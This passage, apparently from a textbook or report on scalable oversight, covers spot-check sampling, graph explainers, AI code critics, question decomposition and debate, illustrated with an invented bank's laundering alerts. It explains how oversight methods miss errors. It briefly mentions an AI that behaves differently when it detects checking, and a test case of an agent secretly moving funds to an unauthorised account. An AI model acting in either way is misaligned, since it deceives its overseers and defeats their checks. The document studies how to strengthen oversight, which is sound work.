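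Passing the audit is weak evidence that the work is correct, so the lab still needs to check a separate sample for errors. People don't always need to understand the work, since the Riemann proof was certified as correct without anyone reading its 17 million lines. An audit is most useful where no certificate exists and the lab relies on its staff to notice when something goes wrong.

### Errors that a sample can hide

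A spot-check counts all errors equally, but some do far more damage than others. Suppose one change in 10,000 lets an attacker take over a company's servers. A sample of 300 changes will probably miss it, and the estimated fault rate will look excellent. If the overseer can tell in advance which cases could do great damage, such as changes to a login system or transfers above £10 million, it is better to examine all of them and sample only the rest.

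Errors also cluster, which makes them easier to miss if the bank draws decisions in batches instead of individually from the whole period. Banks are often tempted to draw batches to save effort. Suppose a data feed breaks on one day in 100, and every decision the AI makes on those days is wrong. If the bank examines 300 decisions drawn individually from the whole period, it has a 95% chance of finding an error. If it picks 30 days at random and examines ten decisions from each, the chance is only 26%, because it has only 30 chances to pick a bad day. Neither method can detect a fault that began after the last sample was drawn.

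A different kind of miss occurs when a property depends on how items are connected. An account from a laundering ring, for example, can look sound on its own, so a full examination has to include the accounts around it. Each case then takes longer to examine, but finding one launderer may lead reviewers to the whole ring.

Reviewers can't settle some cases, however long they spend on them. Two investigators may disagree about a customer's intent, much as the two chemists disagreed about reactions, and the facts needed to settle the matter may not be in any record. Dropping these cases can make the AI look better than it is. Suppose investigators check a sample of 300 cases, can't decide 12 of them, and find no errors in the other 288. If all 12 are sound, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%. If all 12 are errors, it is more than 6%. The bank should report both figures and keep the 12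 cases open, since later events may settle them.

A sample is representative only if the AI treats the sampled cases like all the others. An AI that can detect when its work will be checked may treat those cases differently.

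## Giving the reviewer tools: drawings, explanations and AI critics

Spot-checks only work if the investigator judges each sampled case correctly, and unaided investigators often don't. Software can help by drawing the payments around an account, highlighting the ones that raised its score, or listing possible faults in a piece of code. These tools make a case readable by leaving out most of the data, so an overseer needs to know what each tool leaves out and whether it improves people's decisions.

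### Drawings of a network

The usual drawing is a node-link diagram, with a dot for each account and a line for each link. The main alternative is a matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every account and a mark wherever the row's account has paid the column's. Each mark has its own cell, so a matrix avoids the crossing lines that hide one another in a node-link diagram.

In *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola tested node-link diagrams and matrices on seven tasks, such as finding the most connected node or a common neighbor of two nodes. According to Fekete's later summary (2014), diagrams were better for small, sparse graphs of about 20 nodes, and matrices were easier to read for larger or denser graphs, except when people had to find a path. To follow money from A through C to B in a matrix, a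 reader has to find a mark in A's row, look up which account its column stands for, find that account's row, and start again. Investigators who trace money follow paths like this all the time, so they mostly need diagrams.

Network diagrams become too hard to read reliably at a surprisingly small size. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 people with a background in computer science on 42 diagrams. Each diagram had two highlighted nodes, and participants had to say how many nodes lay on the shortest path between them or answer "unsure". The table shows the network size at which participants began to be wrong or unsure more than half the time.

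| Links per node | Nodes | Total links |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

On diagrams with 75 or more nodes and six links per node, people were right about one time in six, no better than guessing. Pupil size and most measures of brain activity rose as the task got harder, then fell on the hardest diagrams, probably because people had given up.

These drawings were static, though Ghoniem and colleagues let people highlight a node's neighbors with the mouse, which should help. The thresholds would probably be higher with a good interactive tool. Neither experiment asked people to make a decision like an investigator's, so the results show whether people can read a drawing, but not whether it leads to better verdicts. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on graph drawing, found that researchers rarely test such thresholds directly.

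At the invented bank, the average account sends 20 transfers and receives 20. If each transfer involves a different account, a drawing of everything within one step of a suspect has 41 accounts, and a drawing of everything within two steps has about 1,600, nine times as many as the largest diagram in the experiment. The bank therefore has to filter the transfers, which limits what the investigator can find. If it removes transfers below £1,000, a ring that moves money in pieces of £900 disappears, and the drawing looks just as complete. A good tool would show how many transfers it has removed for each account.

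A program can supply a path for a clerk to check, so investigators don't need to trace paths by eye. Drawings are more useful for noticing a shape that nobody thought to search for, and a small picture is enough for that.

### How a graph explainer chooses what to show

A graph explainer picks out the parts of a graph most relevant to the model's score. One widely used explainer, GNNExplainer (Ying et al., 2019), works on graph neural networks, which score a node by combining information from its neighbors, their neighbors, and so on.

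Suppose such a model gives account 7 a score of 0.93 on the basis of 40 transfers around it. The explainer looks for a small set of transfers, S, that produces nearly the same score by itself. In simplified form, it tries to minimize

−ln p(S) + λ × (number of transfers in S),

where p(S) is the score when the model sees only the transfers in S, and λ is a price for each transfer shown. The first term penalizes sets that lose the score, and the second penalizes large sets. With λ set to 0.02, four possible sets compare like this:

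| Transfers the model sees | Score | −ln p(S) | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| A ring of five | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Two transfers from the ring | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Seven payments to one shop | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The ring has the lowest total, so the investigator sees it. Forty transfers have about a trillion possible subsets, so GNNExplainer doesn't try them all. It gives each transfer a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total, and keeps the transfers with the highest weights.

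The ring may not be the model's reason for flagging the account, although the investigator will naturally read it that way. In the table, the seven payments to a shop produce almost the same score without the ring, perhaps because many known mules used that shop and the model learned to give it weight. The ring is enough to produce a high score, but the model might have flagged the account without it. The explainer shows only one set of payments, which here happens to be the set that looks like laundering.

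The bank can test for this by deleting the ring and scoring the account again. If the score stays at about 0.92, the ring wasn't necessary. This test is imperfect, because an account with a few transfers cut out may look unlike any account in the training data, and the model's score for it may be unreliable. The same problem affects p(S), since no real customer makes only five payments.

A faithful explanation can still support a wrong verdict. If the model flags every ring, the explainer will correctly highlight the ring of an innocent family business. An explainer shows how the model reached its score, so it can't add facts about the customer.

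### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations did little to help fraud analysts. In a 2021 experiment by Jesus and others, analysts reviewed real transactions with the data alone, with the data and a model's score, or with the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from three popular methods that list how much each feature of a transaction raised or lowered the score. Analysts were most accurate, though slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only part of the loss. Amarasinghe and others later repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

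A study of drug repurposing was more encouraging. TxGNN, a model that Huang and others published in 2024, predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. It explains each prediction as a path through a graph of medical knowledge, for example from a drug to the protein it acts on and then to the disease. In a small pilot, clinicians and scientists judged the predictions more accurately and confidently when they saw these paths.

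One likely reason for the difference is that each step of a medical path is a claim about biology, which a clinician may already know or can look up, whereas a statement that the transaction amount added 0.2 to the score is a claim about the model, which a fraud analyst cannot check. The fraud analysts also had the full transaction data even without explanations. Without the paths, the clinicians had only a prediction and a confidence score, so almost any relevant information might have helped them.

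A larger experiment separated evidence from verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 70 people, and looked at 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

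People who worked without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement among the versions. When the assistant was right, seeing its reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85%, compared with 79% for the quotations alone. But when it was wrong, people who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people without help, which roughly cancelled out the gains. The quotations alone helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

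When the researchers retested the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A bank that tests a tool on new investigators should therefore test it again a few months later. The size of these effects may also not carry over to transaction graphs, which are much harder to read than sentences and quotations. But a bank can easily apply the basic idea to an alert by showing the investigator the transfers and withholding the score.

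### How many bugs an AI critic finds

An AI critic gives the reviewer specific claims to check. Code is the best domain for testing critics, because researchers can measure whether critics catch bugs that people later confirmed.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built such a test, CRBugBench. They collected bugs that developers had fixed, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and had AI agents review that change without telling them it contained a bug. The agents ranked their findings by severity, and a panel of three language models decided whether any of the top five matched the known bug. The panel's decisions agreed closely with human ones on a sample.

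The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 changes from open-source projects, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, had found 47.7%. Agents found a smaller share of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those discovered only after the change had been merged.

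The AI critics' performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from two very large private codebases at one company than on the open-source projects. Part of the reason is that only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. The odds of finding a visible bug were about 2.6 times the odds of finding one that required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. Non-local properties are therefore hard for critics as well as for people.

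Across six leading models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code, and sometimes accepted what its author had written about it. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described what the condition was supposed to do.

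CRBugBench measures missed bugs but not false alarms, because every change in it contains a known bug. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, included correct programs too. They asked five older language models to judge, without running tests, whether short programs met a written requirement. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix, apparently because being asked for an explanation pushed them to find faults.

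### When a critic has to say yes or no

Shen and colleagues also tested whether critics could reject bad patches that had passed the benchmark's weak tests. Three models from November 2026 reviewed the 90 Django patches whose labels the researchers had rechecked. Each model ran at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. By the corrected labels, 55 patches were wrong and 35 were correct.

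| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The models rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches, depending on the model and the effort. Unlike the critics Jin and Chen studied, these could read files and run tests. Their main error was accepting incorrect patches.

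It may seem odd that a newer model accepts almost half of the wrong patches when an older one finds 72% of known bugs. The patches are harder cases, since each had already passed the tests meant to expose it, while CRBugBench uses bugs that somebody noticed and thought worth fixing. The two studies also count different things. CRBugBench gives credit if the bug appears in a list of findings, but Shen and colleagues counted a patch as caught only if the critic rejected it. Their breakdown of Opus 5.5's reviews at high effort shows how much this matters:

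| | Clearly described the defect | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the patch | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Accepted the patch | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 36 | 19 | 55 |

Opus described the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches (65%), about the rate at which the best agent in CRBugBench found bugs that human reviewers had missed. But it still accepted 14 of those 36 patches. A firm that merged whatever Opus accepted would have merged those 14 and another 11, though a developer who read its comments could have learned of all 36 defects.

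Some of these acceptances may have been right, because the stronger tests may have been too strict. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 patches where the original request may not have required the tested behavior. It accepted only one of the six where the request clearly did, but six patches are too few to support a firm conclusion. Language models sorted the reviews in the table above, and nobody checked the sorting.

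An AI critic that misses some errors can still be useful. If one patch in six is wrong, accepting only the patches that Opus approves at high effort would raise the share that are correct from 83% to 91%. Each review costs about 12 cents, but one in eleven accepted patches would still be wrong.

### People who work with a critic

Most firms show an AI critic's findings to a human reviewer rather than let the critic decide alone, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench. They add the 50% of bugs that people found in the original reviews to the 64.2% of the remaining bugs that the agent found. The 50% results from how they built the benchmark, which has equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging and leaves out bugs that were never found. They also assume that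 people would still find all the same bugs when given the agent's list.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. They planted 48 issues, ranging from poor documentation to logic bugs, in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a perfect review that the researchers had disguised as AI output.

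Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those who started from GPT-4's review also ended up with 50%, although that review already contained 42% of the issues on average. Combining the findings of a developer who worked alone with GPT-4's would have covered about 71% if the two were independent. Instead, the developers who had the review mostly examined the places it pointed to. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked alone.

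The reviews that started from GPT-4's list were longer and reported more issues, about 12 instead of 8, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two other developers rated GPT-4's additional findings as less severe than the planted issues, which the assisted reviewers found no more often than other reviewers did. Counting comments would therefore have made the tool look more useful than it was. Assisted reviews also took longer, averaging 56 minutes compared with 42 for unassisted ones, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

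Developers found as many of the planted issues with the AI review as without it, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) slightly overstates this result when it describes an AI review as a counterproductive starting point. The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each group, and GPT-4 is far weaker than current critics. Developers who received the perfect review kept nearly all of its findings, so a better critic would have produced better reviews, but it would not have made developers look harder at the rest of the code.

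OpenAI's results with CriticGPT look more favorable. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, on people's ratings of different critiques. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

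The researchers also gave contractors the critic's comments as a first draft. On bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's code, contractors with this draft wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than the critic's own, but contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

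The two experiments are fairly consistent. In both, the person's review was about as thorough as the critic's draft or slightly better. This was a big improvement at OpenAI, where the critic was much better than the contractors, and no improvement for Tufano and colleagues, whose developers were already as good as the tool. People helped mainly by removing false claims. If this pattern holds for current critics, showing reviewers the critic's list first will raise their average performance, but they will rarely catch a bug that the critic has missed. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which a critic is most likely to miss.

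Removing false claims takes substantial work. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a study by Steenhoek and others in which 17 professional developers used an AI vulnerability detector on their own code. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers left 60% to 70% of AI review comments unresolved. Some of those comments were probably right, but reviewers who get used to skipping most comments will miss the correct ones too.

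### Whether the reviewer or the tool goes first

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers use an AI review only after finishing their own. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less blindly on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its advice. This order takes at least as long as ordinary review, so it makes most sense for decisions that could do great damage.

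Running the critic first is better than having no real review where people have almost stopped reading, as at the company whose reviewers approved nearly all of the extra changes without comment. Reviewers can then concentrate on what critics do badly. In CRBugBench, agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that depend on knowledge of the project, and human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

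A middle course is to show the evidence first and the verdict later. An investigator at the invented bank could look at the transfers in the ring, write down a judgment, and then see the score of 0.93 and judge the case again. The bank can compare the two judgments to measure the tool's effect. Suppose investigators try this on 200 cases with known answers, and after seeing the score they correct 20 mistakes but abandon 12 right answers. The score has raised their accuracy by four percentage points, and the bank can study the 12 spoiled cases to see where investigators trust it too much. Research on code review has not got much further than this kind of local trial. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists which kinds of evidence help people review AI-written code as a question for future studies.

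Whatever the order, the reviewer should confirm a few facts in the raw data before relying on a tool:

| Tool | What to confirm |
|---|---|
| Drawing | The date, amount and direction of each transfer that matters, and how many transfers the filter removed |
| Graph explainer | The same details for the highlighted transfers, and the model's score once they are deleted |
| Critic that reports a bug | What the program does with the input that supposedly breaks it |
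| Critic that reports nothing | Which files it opened and which tests it ran |

A reported bug is usually the easiest of these to check. Of the 232 reviews in which Shen and colleagues' critics rejected a patch, 216 included a specific input with its output, or a command with its result. A developer can rerun the command in seconds, which is a better check than rereading the critic's argument. The developer still has to decide whether the behavior matters, because most of the critics' rejections of correct patches described a real defect that the official fix also had.

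When a critic reports nothing, the developer has no claim to test. The list of opened files can show that the critic skipped relevant ones, but a complete list is weak evidence of a good review, since the agents in CRBugBench nearly always opened the faulty file and often still missed the bug. The firm can find out how reliable clean reports are only by spot-checking changes that the critic passed.

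## Splitting the judgment into parts

Drawings and critics help one reviewer with a whole case. Decomposition splits the case into questions so small that nobody has to understand all of it to answer one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the main question at the top of a tree, and keep splitting it until one person or a trusted program can answer each question at the bottom. These bottom questions are the leaves.
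2. Give each leaf only the data it needs.
3. Have people or programs answer the leaves without seeing the AI's verdict.
4. Combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Re-check a random sample of the leaves.

### The ring around account 7

In an invented example, a bank's AI claims that account 7 belongs to a money-laundering ring of five accounts. The bank could break that claim down into 12 smaller claims, none of which is split further.

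| Question | Leaves | Data needed | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns each account? | 5 | Identity documents and the company register | Lookup |
| Does each transfer match the sender's stated business? | 5 | The transfer, its invoice and the sender's file | Judgment |
| Does the money return to account 7? | 1 | The ledger | Lookup by a program |
| Is the timing unusual? | 1 | Dates of these transfers and of similar firms' transfers | Lookup, once someone has defined "unusual" |

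The rule might be to report the ring if the money returns, the timing is unusual, at least three of the five transfers don't match, and no single declared owner controls all five accounts. The last condition clears the family business with subsidiaries, which a check for the ring alone would have flagged. It would also clear a launderer who openly owned all five accounts, so someone has to decide whether the bank can accept that.

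Splitting the question divides the judgment about intent between the five judgment leaves and the rule, but doesn't remove it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about checking safety research written by AI. Experts will still disagree on some leaves, but splitting helps if each leaf is easier to judge than the whole.

### From iterated amplification to film reviews

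The idea of overseeing AI by splitting a judgment into parts comes largely from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). The paper proposes iterated amplification, a way to train AI on tasks too large for a person to judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current AI answer them, and the person combines the answers, looking at only small parts of the data. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, which lets it help with slightly harder questions when the cycle repeats.

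One test task was to find the distance between two nodes in a graph with 64 nodes and 128 edges. The task was split into smaller and smaller questions, down to ones such as whether an edge runs from one given node to another. The AI learned this and four other tasks almost as quickly as an AI trained on the correct final answers. But a hand-written program did all the splitting, so the experiments give no evidence that people can split real questions.

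Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran an experiment with people to study factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small piece of the problem. An expert read a film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed, which is called a weakest-link rule.

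The experiment collected 2,722 judgments on arguments about 49 reviews. Judges who saw only the claim could do no better than guess. With two-level trees, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. However, Ought chose the cutoffs for passing a step after seeing the results. Accuracy in three other settings was between 55% and 67%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%.

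Nine false claims passed at the cutoff used to study the mistakes. In eight of them, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was glad about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could submit only quotations, which cannot show that evidence is missing. A bank should therefore let objectors write their own sentences, such as "nothing here shows who owns the fourth account".

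### How small errors add up

Suppose a tree has 100 leaves, each answer is right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all 100 answers are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Under a weakest-link rule, one wrong "fail" rejects a sound case, so about 63% of sound cases would fail.

Re-checking a sample of leaves can easily hide this. If the bank re-checks 300 leaves and finds no mistakes, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%. But at a 1% error rate, most 100-leaf trees would contain a mistake. Only about 11% of 12-leaf trees would contain one at the same rate, so smaller trees are safer.

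Redundancy can fix much of this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks the puzzle takes just over a million moves, and the system made every one correctly, whereas language models had normally gone wrong within a few hundred. The system asked a language model for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also discarded badly formatted answers, because a model that gets the format wrong has often reasoned wrongly too.

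If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p at 0.99 and a required lead of two votes, each leaf has a 99.99% chance of coming out right. All 100 leaves then come out right about 99% of the time, which requires about 204 answers instead of 100.

The formula works only if p is above one half, because otherwise voting makes the result worse. It also assumes that people make mistakes independently, so voting wouldn't have helped Michigan's investigators, who all saw the same misleading wage averages. If half of the 1% error rate comes from misleading records that fool everybody, the 100-leaf tree will be entirely right only about 60% of the time, however many people vote. Unlike the puzzle, a laundering case also doesn't come with a known way to split it into steps.

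Another repair is a combining rule that tolerates some failures. Suppose a bank checks 100 invoices from a supplier and accepts the supplier if at least 95 look genuine. With the same 1% error rate, an honest supplier would fail only about one time in 2,000. This works when the leaves are separate pieces of evidence for one conclusion and the bank can accept a few bad invoices. It doesn't work when every leaf matters, since one missing transfer breaks a payment route and one exploitable flaw makes a program insecure.

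Tolerant rules also go wrong when the bank counts the same evidence several times. Suppose the odds that an account launders money are 1 to 100, and four leaves each produce a finding that is five times as common among launderers as among other customers. If the findings are independent, the bank can multiply the odds by five four times, which gives 6.25 to 1, or a probability of 86%. But if somebody mistakenly registered a car dealer as a restaurant, that one error could make its payments look too large, too infrequent, badly timed and addressed to the wrong suppliers. The four findings would then provide about as much evidence as one, and the probability would be about 5%.

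Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing oversight protocol handles this properly. A bank can at least list which records each leaf depends on and treat leaves that share a doubtful record as one finding.

### When a specialist can only rule out one answer

Some judgments need several kinds of expertise, and each expert can judge only one field. When a large online service fails, for example, the fault may be in any of four components, and no engineer knows all four. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy using specialists who can often say only that the fault isn't in their own component.

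Suppose an AI has named the faulty component in 400 past failures. For each failure, the firm picks one of the four teams at random and asks whether the fault was in its component. About 100 answers will be yes, which settles those cases. The other 300 answers each rule out one component. Suppose that in 20 of those 300 cases, the AI had blamed the component that the team ruled out.

These 20 are definitely errors, but there must be others. Whenever the AI was wrong, it identified one of the three sound components as faulty. The firm had asked about one of those three at random, so it had a one in three chance of exposing each error. The 20 exposed errors therefore suggest about 60 errors in 300, or an accuracy of 80%.

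In general, if there are K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of cases, the estimate is

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

Here that is 3 × 280/300 − 2 = 0.80, or 80%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. Its 95% margin is about 8.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if the firm had known the true cause of all 300 failures. The firm would need 3.5 times as many cases to get the smaller margin from ruled-out components alone. It can also use the 100 settled cases. If the AI was right in 82 of them, weighting the two estimates by their precision gives about 81%, with a margin of about 6 points.

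The method assumes that each failure has exactly one cause on the list and that the firm chooses teams at random. If the firm always asked the team the AI blamed, every "no" would expose an error, and the formula would give an accuracy of minus 200%.

The specialists must also be right about their own field, and a team may have reasons to deny a fault. If the teams wrongly deny five of their 100 faults, the AI will probably have blamed the right team for four of the five. The firm will count those four correct judgments as errors, and the estimate will fall from 80% to about 76%.

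Yin and colleagues tested the statistics on questions with known answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad collection of exam questions, a small OpenAI model scored 78.0% against the full answer key. Estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points between repetitions. Combining ordinary labels with a larger number of ruled-out options gave 78.0% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports that the AI had to sort into 16 industries, where ruling out one option gives very little information. Ruled-out industries alone gave an average estimate of 11%, compared with 19% from ordinary labels.

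A program generated all the ruled-out options from the answer keys, so the tests don't show that real specialists can supply them reliably. The method also grades the AI over many cases and can't confirm any single diagnosis.

### When the AI draws the tree

Writing a tree for every alert takes time, so people may want the AI to do it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions where the model had been least confident. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered those it was confident about, and passed the remaining fifth of the subtasks to people recruited online. It then combined the answers.

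The results depended heavily on the type of question. On factual questions that require several separate lookups, accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the model alone. On graduate-level science questions, which require considering several constraints together, accuracy fell from 50% for people alone to 8%.

The procedure got every item wrong in three sets of deception tasks, which asked whether somebody, usually an AI, was acting deceptively. Each set contributed at most ten items, but the reason for the failure is clear from the trees of subtasks. In one case, an AI agent had secretly moved funds to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, and answered all of them itself with high confidence. None of the subtasks was to judge whether the agent was acting suspiciously. Re-checking the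 answers would have been useless, since all 14 could be correct and the verdict still wrong.

The follow-up *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of safety-related tasks and newer models. With AI-written subtasks, the majority answer of three people was right 64.5% of the time, up from 62.5% without help. But people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that the AI got wrong when it worked alone, which are the questions where an overseer needs people most.

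One likely reason is that the AI had already filled in most of the answers. On a set of questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The study compared conditions but did not establish cause and effect. Still, leaving the subtask answers blank takes little effort. A person should also write the decisive question into the tree before the AI adds anything, and compare the finished tree with the original claim.

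Even a carefully written tree can miss fraud if every leaf looks innocent on its own. Suppose five firms each pay account 7 for "consulting", and five clerks check one invoice each. Every invoice is plausible, but all five have the same wording and consecutive numbers. The bank needs a separate leaf that compares the invoices with one another. With 100 invoices there are 4,950 pairs, so a program would have to compare them, and someone would have to tell it what similarities to look for.

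### One ring or two

For some properties, no combination of small views is enough. Suppose 12 accounts each pay exactly one other account and receive money from exactly one. They might form a single ring of 12 or two separate rings of six. The difference matters if the bank wants to know whether money from one account could have reached another, because money can't pass between separate rings.

The bank gives each of 12 clerks one account and everything within two payments of it, with the account numbers removed for privacy. Each clerk sees a line of five accounts, with money entering at one end and leaving at the other, whether the accounts form the single ring or the two smaller rings. All 12 clerks will therefore file the same report in both situations, so no rule for combining the reports can tell the two apart, and using more clerks or more careful ones wouldn't help.

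The AI can add labels that let people verify the property through small checks. To show that there are two rings, it colors every account red or blue. Each clerk confirms that their account and the one it pays have the same color, and someone confirms that both colors are used. If all the checks pass, no money moves between red and blue accounts.

To show that there is one ring, the AI numbers the accounts from 1 to 12. Each clerk confirms that their account pays the account with the next number, and the clerk for account 12 confirms that it pays account 1. If every clerk confirms this, the money must pass through all 12 accounts before it returns to where it started, so the accounts form one ring. A ring of six would fail the check because the money would return after only six payments.

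Christiano and colleagues' graph tasks support this reply, since their program broke questions about distances across a whole graph into questions about single edges and neighbors. The same approach sometimes works for code. A program can list every caller of the function that crashes when num_splits is zero, and a developer can check each one.

In each of these cases, somebody already knew which property to ask about. An overseer who wants to know whether a codebase has any vulnerability has no complete list of the ways distant files can interact. AI critics are also weakest at finding bugs caused by these interactions, so they may leave the same questions out of the tree as the overseer does.

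## Running a debate or cross-examination over data the judge cannot read

An overseer who splits a judgment into smaller questions has to know which ones to ask. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, leaves that choice to a second AI whose job is to find the flaw. The two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who is weaker than they are or sees less of the data.

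*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One AI has written a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the firm runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the firm runs.

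### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, one AI (the prover) writes out every step of a computation. Another (the challenger) disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step.

Suppose a prover claims that account 7 at the invented bank received £412,000 last year, when the true figure is £480,000. The prover has to go through all 40 million transfers and write a running total after each one. The challenger points to line 23,104,557:

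| Total before | Transfer | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| £310,000 | £68,000 to account 7 | £310,000 |

The judge reads this line and rejects the claim.

If the claim is false, there is always such a line. The total starts at zero, which is correct, and if every line followed properly from the one before, the last total would be correct too. So if the last total is wrong, the first line with a wrong total must contain an addition error. If the claim is true and the prover has done the sum properly, the challenger has no error to point to.

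Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much the judge has to read. They treat a computation as a network of very simple steps, each of which turns two bits into one. To pick out one step, the challenger needs log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of steps. The judge reads those, then the result that the prover wrote for the step and the step's two inputs, which makes

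log₂(size) + 3 bits.

For a computation of a billion steps, log₂(size) is just under 30, so the judge reads 33 bits. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

There is little room to improve on this. If a judge reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, it can reach only about a million different positions in the data. If the right answer depends on two million bits, some of them can never affect the verdict, so the judge will sometimes get it wrong. In general, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on n bits of data.

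The same method shortens other debates. If the judge would need a long calculation to decide who won, the prover can write out that calculation too, and the challenger can point to a false step in it.

### What the 33 bits assume

The bound assumes that the judge can check any single step, which is easy for a line of addition but much harder for a step such as "this payment fits the customer's business".

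Debate also assumes an opponent who can find the false step and is willing to point it out. In the proof, both debaters have unlimited computing power, although in the ledger example the challenger only has to redo the sum. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, with the right incentives, at least one of which is truthful. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same false step.

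Finally, as with a certificate, the judge has to check against the bank's own ledger, which has to be correct. If a broken data feed lost some transfers before they reached the ledger, every step will pass the check but the total will be wrong.

The bound is a theorem about ideal debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few checks are enough for debates between real language models, and only experiments can show how accurate real judges are.

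### A debate about account 7

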